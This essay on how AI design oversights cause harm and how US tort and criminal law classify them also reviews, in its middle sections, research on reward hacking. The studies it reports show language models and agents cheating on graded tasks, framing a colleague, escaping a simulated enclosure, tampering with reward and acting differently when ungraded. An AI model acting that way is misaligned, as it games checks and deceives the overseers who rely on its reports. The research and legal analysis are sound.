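# When AI systems go out of control through design oversights, and how the law classifies the failure

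## What a design oversight is, and the legal categories it can fall into

A design oversight is a factor that a system's makers overlooked or misjudged, and that later makes the system act against their intent. Such oversights are easy to make in artificial intelligence (AI) systems because the makers supply an objective, some rules and a lot of training data instead of specifying each action, and the system then operates in circumstances they have not seen. When harm follows, a court has to place it in a legal category, and nearly all of these categories predate AI.

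Suppose a company runs 400 delivery robots on the pavements of a coastal city. Its engineers tested them in rain, in snow and in the dark, but did not think of flooded streets. The software steers towards flat, unobstructed ground, which still water resembles. One evening a storm overwhelms the drains, and a robot rolls into a flooded street. Its remote operator sees only a dot on a map, which stops moving. Salt water reaches the battery, which catches fire against the wall of an apartment building. Several residents suffer burns, and the losses come to $60 million.

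The robot was out of control for those few minutes, which means only that it acted against its designers' intent and that the people responsible did not notice or could not stop it in time. It had not broken any instruction, because its specification (the objective, rules and limits the engineers had given it) contained nothing about water, although every engineer would have wanted it to stay out.

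### Four types of oversight

The flood is a missing situation. The city's weather includes floods, but the system's operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, users and tasks that designers build and test it for, did not. In a real case of the same mistake, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled almost 4,000 of them in June 2026 because the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

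A wrong objective would also have caused the fire. If the company had scored its route planner only on minutes per delivery, a robot that recognised water would still drive through it whenever the detour took longer. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a milder case at Starbucks, where scheduling software assigned shifts according to predicted store traffic. The software prioritised the company's savings and did not account for employees' need for a steady income, so their shifts kept changing at short notice and their weekly hours varied widely.

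Designers can also make false assumptions about the human user. The robot's designers may have assumed that one operator could watch forty green dots and step in within seconds. Car makers have relied on a similar assumption. Hoffmann reports that US safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The driver was supposed to be the backup, but no human could have taken over in that time.

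The last type is a false assumption about the surroundings or the safeguards. The engineers may have believed that the city's road-closure feed would list flooded streets, when it lists only roadworks. They can also be wrong about human safeguards. ETS, an international testing organisation, ran voice-recognition software over recordings of an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass, to find hired stand-ins. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and whoever designed the process had counted on them to notice if the software was faulty. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. That figure should have made everyone stop, but the reviewers still confirmed more than half of the flagged results as invalid. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the results.

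One accident can involve several of these. The labels are useful because each directs an investigator to different evidence: the scoring rule if the objective was wrong, the test plan if the designers overlooked a situation, and trials with real operators if the designers were wrong about users. For the road-closure feed, the investigator would check the contract with the city and whether anyone had read it.

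### Sabotage, misuse and broken parts

This does not cover a robot that a hacker steers into the water or one that a customer loads with fireworks. Hoffmann similarly classes systems built to do harm, misuse by users, and cyberattacks as intentional, and she classes failures of the AI, failures of the humans overseeing it, and harm from using a working system where it does not fit as unintentional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions. Design oversights occur in all of Hoffmann's unintentional groups, which is one reason counts of them are hard to find. In a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on press reports, she linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. But that group also includes ordinary malfunctions, and journalists' interest largely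 determines which cases enter the database.

A cracked battery seal on one robot is a component failure. If the seal was intact but the engineers chose a type that resists only splashes, all 400 robots have the same weakness and the fault is in the design.

Coding errors are hard to classify under this distinction. Arkansas used an algorithm to set home care hours for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so more than 19% of beneficiaries got a wrong calculation. A programmer may have written a rule down wrongly, or nobody may have thought the rule through. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Whatever caused the errors, the lack of any working check looks like an oversight itself.

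Intent is also a matter of degree. Hoffmann notes that many cases fall between pure accident and deliberate harm because developers neglected to think about effects, or recklessly ignored effects that were easy to foresee. Much of the law on the subject exists to grade these cases.

### Who can bring a case

In the United States the fire could lead to several lawsuits and, less probably, a prosecution.

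| Category | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | An injured person, against the maker or a seller | This unit departed from its intended design, and the departure caused the harm | Damages, however careful the maker was |
| Design defect | An injured person, against the maker or a seller | A foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced | Damages, and the same exposure for every other unit |
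| Warning defect | An injured person, against the maker or a seller | A foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced | Damages |
| Negligence | An injured person, against anyone whose carelessness contributed | Duty, breach, causation, and harm within the scope of the risk | Damages, often smaller if the claimant was careless too |
| Crime | A public prosecutor, against a person or a company | The conduct and the mental element that the offence requires | Conviction, with a fine or, for a person, possibly prison |

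A civil claimant has to show that the facts are more likely true than not. A prosecutor has to prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

### Three kinds of product defect

The defect categories come from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a restatement of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars. A restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts have widely adopted these categories. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints the definitions.

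A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own intended design. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, gives the example of a car whose steering wheel jams. The flooded robot followed its design, and the other 399 would have done the same in that street. Similarly, all the recalled Waymo taxis had the same gap in their software. A design oversight is therefore almost never a manufacturing defect, which puts the injured person at a disadvantage because manufacturing defect claims are easier to win.

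Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing or design defect can change what a claimant must prove, as the Texas case *Ford v. Ledesma* shows. The rear axle assembly of a nearly new Ford pickup came apart, and the truck struck two parked cars; the parties disputed which happened first. Jurors found a manufacturing defect by eleven votes to one and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors to decide whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they might have based their verdict on a design defect, for which a Texas claimant has to prove a safer alternative design. The burned residents therefore cannot avoid having to propose a safer design for the robot by calling the fault a manufacturing defect.

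A product is defective in design when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of that alternative leaves it not reasonably safe. For the robot, the alternative might be a water sensor. Courts differ on whether to test a design by users' expectations or by weighing its risks against its utility, and the European Union's new directive starts from the safety that people are entitled to expect. A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of them leaves it not reasonably safe. A claim based on this defect would help the residents very little, because a warning in the operator's manual would not have reached them and nobody can write a specific warning about a danger that nobody has thought of.

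Strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness or intent, only partly describes the law on design defects, although lawyers often apply the term to product liability generally. A claimant who alleges a design defect is challenging the maker's own standard, so a court cannot judge the design by that standard and must weigh risks against costs instead. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, concludes that negligence principles govern design and warning cases whatever the claim is called.

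In *Bilotta v. Kelley* (1984), a Minnesota court described a design defect as lying in a "consciously chosen design", one that the maker had settled on after balancing many factors. That description fits oversights poorly, because nobody chose to leave the water sensor off the robot. For defects that result from an error, the committee that drafts the state's jury instructions suggested an extra sentence, under which jurors would assume that the maker knew of the risk and then judge whether the design was reasonable. Taken literally, this would treat makers as knowing about dangers that nobody could have discovered, so the committee limited it to cases with some evidence that the maker knew or should have known of the risk. Jurors must still decide what the engineers could have found out, though they need not work out what the engineers actually thought.

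The Restatement expects few disputes over whether the risks of mechanical products were foreseeable. Experts generally know the physical risks of an ordinary use, or can learn them, and the Restatement considers it fair to treat the maker as having that knowledge. It expects harder disputes over drugs, medical devices and toxic chemicals, where the claimant has to show that the relevant experts knew of the risk or should have known. An AI product could fall into either group. The risk of salt water damaging batteries clearly belongs with the mechanical risks, while a learned route planner's response to an input unlike anything in its training data is closer to a drug's side effect. Jurors may also find a design defective even if no manufacturer had adopted or considered the safer alternative, so the lack of a water sensor in competing products would not fully answer the claim.

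Scholars disagree about whether the old categories work for AI. Shrestha thinks they work for "automated" AI, whose harms trace back to human design, but not for "autonomous" AI, which learns from its environment and acts on its own judgement. For autonomous AI, she would have courts weigh whether the maker or the user had more influence on what the system did. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general tort and criminal law are ready for AI, and that rules written for one technology soon become brittle. Dickinson seems right about the flooded robot, because arguing that a delivery robot in a coastal city should cope with water requires no theory of machine judgement. Shrestha's concern is stronger when no expert can identify the design choice that produced the behaviour, because the claimant must then propose an alternative to an unknown choice.

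### Negligence, and the sum a designer never did

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A negligence claim does not require a product, so it can be brought against the company that operated the robots as well as the one that built them. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the conduct was careless because it risked that kind of harm.

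That last element rules out more cases than one might expect. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, repeats the classic illustration in which a father hands his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Similarly, if a technician strains her back lifting the burned robot into a van, her injury comes from the robot's weight, which planning for floods would not have reduced.

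For breach, the standard tool comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York harbour cast off a line, six barges drifted away together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore since the previous evening and nobody aboard saw the leak. She sank with a cargo of flour. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that a barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Somebody who omits a precaution is careless if

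B < P × L.

Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no figures into it, but it is easy to do so for the robot. Suppose that water sensors for the whole fleet would have cost $2 million, and that the chance of such a fire over the fleet's working life was 5%. Then P × L is 0.05 × $60 million, or $3 million, which is more than the sensors would have cost, so reasonable care required them. The break-even point is where P equals 2/60, about 3.3%. If the true chance was 1%, the expected loss was only $600,000, and leaving the sensors off was no breach, even though the building burned. The calculation also assumes that the sensors would prevent every such fire. If they would stop only half, then at the 5% chance they would avert $1.5 million of expected loss, which is less than they cost.

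A design oversight is a risk that the designer left out of the cost-benefit calculation. The robot's engineers never considered the flood, so they in effect set P, the probability of harm, at zero, rather than estimating it at 1% and deciding against the sensors. At zero, any precaution would have looked too expensive. A court cannot accept that figure, because the most careless designers would then be the safest from liability. It cannot use hindsight either, because by the trial the fire has happened and P looks like 1. It has to decide what P a reasonable designer would have used when designing the robot.

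Foreseeability is part of the Restatement's definition of negligence. Zipursky explains that the quantities to balance are the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm, judged from the position of a reasonable person. Someone can therefore be negligent without having actually foreseen the danger. Inadvertent carelessness counts as much as deliberate carelessness, and reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely a harm is.

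Investigating a risk can matter more than buying the sensor, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reasonable engineer, before looking into it, would have thought it 10% likely that the city floods often enough to make P 5%, and otherwise that P is practically nil. P then averages 0.5% and the expected loss is $300,000, too little to justify spending $2 million on sensors. A $50,000 study of the drainage records would have settled how often the city floods. One time in ten, the study would lead the company to buy the sensors and avoid $3 million of expected loss, a gain of $1 million. The study is therefore worth $100,000 on average, twice what it costs, and the engineers' breach was failing to investigate.

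Whether the judge or the jury should estimate P is contested. Judges sometimes rule that a harm was unforeseeable and that the defendant therefore owed no duty, which leaves the jury nothing to decide. The Restatement disapproves of this practice. It treats the degree of foreseeability as part of breach, which a jury should decide unless reasonable minds could not differ. Hand's own reasoning suggests how a court can estimate P without statistics. He concluded from the short January days and the wartime traffic that the barge owner should have expected other crews to work in haste and without proper care. The robot's designers, by contrast, assumed that their operator would do the job properly.

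### When an oversight could be a crime

Most crimes require a mental element, which is a state of mind that the prosecutor has to prove. The American Law Institute also drafted the Model Penal Code, in which it urges legislatures to rewrite their criminal statutes around four such states, ranked from most to least culpable (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). Section 2.02 (reproduced in the University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Model Penal Code*) applies to the robot case roughly as follows.

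- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious object. An engineer sends the robot into the water to burn the building down.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain. A manager has no wish to burn anything but knows that the robot will, and wants the delivery made.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. An engineer has watched a test robot drive into a pond and catch fire, and releases the fleet unchanged.
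- **Criminal negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk, and the failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Nobody thought of floods in a city that floods every autumn.

Somebody who never thought of a risk cannot have consciously disregarded it, so a pure oversight can be at most criminal negligence. Emails and test logs matter so much to prosecutors because one message in which a colleague raised the risk of flooding may turn negligence into recklessness. It does not if the team considered floods and honestly but wrongly judged them too rare to matter, because the team was then not aware of a substantial risk.

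Even criminal negligence is seldom enough for a conviction. When a statute names no mental state, the code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness, so an oversight is criminal only where the legislature has expressly made negligence sufficient, as many have for causing a death. The code also allows for minor violations and regulatory offences with no mental element. Some scholars would remove negligence from criminal law altogether because a negligent defendant is unaware of the danger. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the code drafters' reply that the prospect of punishment gives people an additional motive to think before they act. This argument works best for a single person, whom the threat of punishment could make more attentive. In a team of fifty engineers, nobody may have been responsible for considering floods. The code counts a corporation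 as a "person" where relevant, but the prosecutor must still show what the corporation should have perceived.

The code sets no numerical threshold for "gross". A company that fails to spend $2 million to avert an expected loss of $3 million has fallen short of reasonable care, but a prosecutor would struggle to call the shortfall gross. If a $20,000 software update would have kept the robots out of the water, the expected loss was 150 times the cost of preventing it, and a jury might consider the same failure to mention floods gross.

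## Experiments in which systems followed the objective as written

A jury deciding whether the robot's engineers should have thought of floods could look at the city's weather records. When the oversight is in the objective, much of the comparable evidence comes from laboratories. Since 2016, researchers have published experiments in which a learning system did what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted. A court could ask whether later designers should have known about these experiments.

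### How a stand-in goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Measuring how well millions of attempts meet the designer's goal is usually impractical, so the designer rewards a substitute measure. This works while the substitute rises and falls with the goal. It fails when the program tries something that scores well on the substitute but poorly on the goal, because training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

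Suppose the delivery company wants customers to receive their parcels (R), but its software records only whether the robot's lid opened at the right address (R′). A robot that waits at the door finds somebody at home 70% of the time, so waiting scores 0.7 on both measures. A robot that tips the parcel out at the gate and leaves scores 1.0 on R′, although only 10% of customers receive the parcel. The software starts by tipping on 1% of deliveries. As a simplification, suppose each round of training multiplies each behaviour's frequency by its R′ score and rescales the total to 100%. The odds of tipping against waiting then grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, every round.

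| Round of training | Parcels tipped out at the gate | Measured score (R′) | Parcels received (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 69% |
| 13 | 51% | 85% | 39% |
| 26 | 99% | 99.7% | 11% |

The company's measured score improves in every round, so nobody who watches only that number has a reason to stop.

Training could reinforce tipping only because the software had tried it, so a program that can discover more shortcuts is more exposed to this failure. If the company spot-checks deliveries by phoning customers, and scores any tipped parcel it finds as zero, tipping loses its advantage once the checks catch more than 30% of cases. But at an address where nobody is ever home, waiting scores nothing, so tipping scores higher unless the checks catch every case. A program is therefore especially likely to learn to cheat from tasks it cannot complete honestly.

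### The boat and the coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early example, a boat race. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used it to test how well learning programs could race, and assumed that the score would reflect finishing. Their program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI partly trained ChatGPT on user approval, which, like the game's score, is a stand-in for the intended goal.

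Google DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate that rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best, unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position on the course has a value, and the boat gains the difference when it advances and loses the same amount when it goes back. A full circle therefore earns nothing, even if the designer did not know that the lagoon existed.

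A program can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is exactly right. When it does so competently in new conditions, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin worth 10 points. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the programs still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and it was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

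The researchers could not tell what the finished program was pursuing without a further experiment. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so they made the wall passable. The program ran through it in all 114 trials. But the component that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the component that chooses the program's moves.

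Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. But a designer who varies the coin's position must already know that position is the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that corrected its goal by continuing to learn in the new levels, without any information about reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer had wanted lines.

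An investigator can tell the two mechanisms apart by the system's score on its written reward. The boat scored very high, while the coin program scored badly once the coin moved. A high score at the time of an accident suggests a fault in the scoring rule, while a low one suggests that training left out the conditions the system faced.

### Cheating in commercial training

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The study extended this research from games to language models trained on Anthropic's own programming tasks. The researchers told a model about certain cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents, and then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program early with a code that signals success. Models that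 learned to cheat then misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. A flaw in how training tasks are graded could therefore affect a product's behavior well beyond those tasks.

Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, using four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, two of the four learned to cheat.

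The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one run, a model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on a test that gave it the chance, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on three other tests. Two of the models also misbehaved more after being trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers had not seen this in their models. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from the documents rather than the cheating. The replication supports the claim that flawed scoring teaches models to cheat, but gives weaker support to the claim that cheating leads to wider misbehaviour.

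Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds evidence from the training of its commercial models. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. By spring Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train a model) faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In some cases automated monitors had already found a flaw, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

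Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments where it knew a model could cheat, to measure what such flaws can do. In simulations, some drawing on the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, this model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several public Claude models. The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the training caused the change. It does not show how likely ordinary training is to cause harm, because Anthropic chose only environments it knew to be faulty, and the company does not regard cheating as the only cause of misbehaviour.

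Testing before release may not reveal the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its audits had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as it later found when studying its models' security incidents. An experiment from July offers one possible reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the automated grader rewarded a certain programming style and that the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap of 60 percentage points would show how far the model followed the grader.

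The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. In a late version, what the documents had described as rewarded also strongly affected whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues compare this with the coin. The convenient proxy here is the grader's approval, and a model that pursues that approval may behave well in every test but differently when nobody is grading.

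### How often current agents cheat

The most direct measurements concern AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on difficult tasks that each contained a clue to a shortcut, though the context made clear that the agents should do their own work. In one task, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues, but the image file points to another file that holds the coordinates. Trying to open the second file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not. Averaged over ten categories, the agents' cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. The table shows results for five of the agents in three of the categories.

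| Agent | All ten categories | Mathematical research | Client documents | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

These rates measure how often agents took planted opportunities to cheat. They are not accident rates, and a low rate does not prove that an agent is honest elsewhere. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating substantially but did not end it. In one recorded case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues and used fewer of those they found, as expected from the delivery example.

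The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Across nine categories, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own tools and 97% with a general-purpose set. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore change the failure rate without changing the model, which makes it harder to determine whose design was defective.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined recorded successes on existing tests. On one set of software repairs, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% to 68%, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions were not identical, and the newest models also passed slightly fewer tasks, but their cheating rates are close to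 those in the table. The models usually cheated by reading the finished repair in the project's version history. Developers may well have trained their models not to use this well-known trick. If so, that training did not prevent cheating in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra still cheated 90% of the time.

Other tests show the same unevenness. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted four types of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even with loopholes of the same type. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured far lower rates of reward hacking, from 0% to 13.9%, on a different set of tasks and mostly older models. Together, these studies show that agents cheat, but they do not give designers a reliable estimate of how often a new product will.

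### A fix for failures that somebody has already described

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on whether a safer design was available. In the study, AI agents tried to repair ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and built on whatever scored best. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

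For each test, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closed. A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.98 has closed 0.48 of a possible 0.50, or 96%. The best method for reward hacking also averaged 96%, in a model with two billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to a model twice the size. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the processors. This means that B, the burden of taking precautions in Hand's formula, can be very small.

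A defendant could point to several limits of the study. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo. When the agents optimised against a single test, the result did not generalise, so a developer needs several good tests of a failure before it can train the failure away, and no tests exist for a failure that nobody has described. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, although none of those attempts produced a reported method. The study supports the claim that a safer design was available only where the failure was well known and measurable, and even there mainly for small models.

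### Knowing the class without the instance

OpenAI's researchers did not predict that the boat in CoastRunners would circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A designer today can foresee from the published record that learning systems will exploit gaps between the score and the aim, but may not be able to predict which gap a new product will exploit.

A claimant would argue that it is enough for the class of failure to have been foreseeable, because negligence requires foreseeability of the kind of harm, not of the exact course of events. A decade of publications is also good evidence that the relevant experts knew of the risk. They would also count against Europe's development-risk defence, which covers defects that the knowledge of the time could not have revealed.

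*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about lawyers who file briefs containing cases that a chatbot invented. It calls such inventions a foreseeable engineering risk because a known mechanism can produce them, and it rejects the excuse that the software was a black box. The paper's mathematics is weak support for this, because it reduces a language model to one simplified component with values the researchers assigned. It shows how an answer could turn false but doesn't predict when a real product's answer will. The risk is foreseeable even without the mathematics, because chatbots have already misled many lawyers.

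The defendant can concede all of this and still deny a breach. Hand's test weighs a particular precaution, and knowing that systems game their scores does not identify one. Scattering the coins would not have taught the maze program whether to prefer yellow things or lines, and in a commercial product many features coincide during training. Obvious patches may also fail. Luo and colleagues blocked a recorded cheat and found that the protected answer could still be reached another way. In Phan and colleagues' tests, a reminder to do its own work made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. If knowing about this class of failure were enough to prove carelessness, every maker of a learning system would be negligent whenever the system found a shortcut, which would in effect be strict liability.

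This reply works against a claim that the designer should have closed one particular shortcut, but it is weaker against a claim that the designer should have taken general precautions. Suppose a product has 100 possible shortcuts, each with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected loss from each is $10,000, so a designer is not careless for declining to spend $20,000 to close any one of them. Together, however, the shortcuts carry an expected loss of $1 million. If a review of the system's highest-scoring runs costs $300,000 and would catch half of the shortcuts, it averts $500,000 of expected loss, and reasonable care requires it even though nobody can say beforehand what it will find. If it would catch only a quarter, it averts $250,000, which is less than it costs.

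The dispute then depends on how well general precautions work, which experts can test. Watching the boat for a few laps would have exposed the problem with almost no effort. Varying the training conditions and having an agent try again after each repair have also worked in the experiments, though mostly on a small scale. A claimant's best evidence may be in the developer's files. Once a monitor has flagged a particular environment and a reviewer has wrongly dismissed the warning, the developer can no longer argue that it knew only about the general class of failure.

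## Uber's test car in Tempe, where only the safety driver was charged

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Investigators found no broken part. Uber already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks and trained its operators to watch for them, whereas the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners had surprised OpenAI's researchers.

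### The last six seconds

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates crashes to prevent others and does not assign legal fault.

It was dark, but the street was lit. The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the limit, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on the left. Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever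 the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the class is new |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary, alternating |
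| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer round, and braking is on hold |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown a path into the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. When it kept one classification long enough to make a new prediction, it expected her to travel along the road like a car or a cyclist.

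The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and it had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Even without that goal, it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, or if it had kept her past positions when her classification changed.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g and limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

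A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Immediate full braking might just have saved her, though any lag in the brakes would have used up the margin. Under Uber's limits, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, longer than the time remaining. Removing the delay but keeping the limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35.

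The XC90 also came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, the car missed her 17 times and hit her at under 10 mph the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

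### Oversights and trade-offs

Uber deliberately chose the one-second delay and switched off Volvo's braking. It chose the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It switched off Volvo's braking because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. By December 2018 Uber had solved both problems by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

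Uber also designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The wish to avoid false alarms explains this rule less well, because the software had already spent a second checking the hazard by then.

Discarding an object's earlier positions when its classification changed looks more like a true oversight. This may be sensible when the software has misjudged an object once, but apparently nobody had considered an object whose classification kept changing, although a person pushing a bicycle at night is an obvious example.

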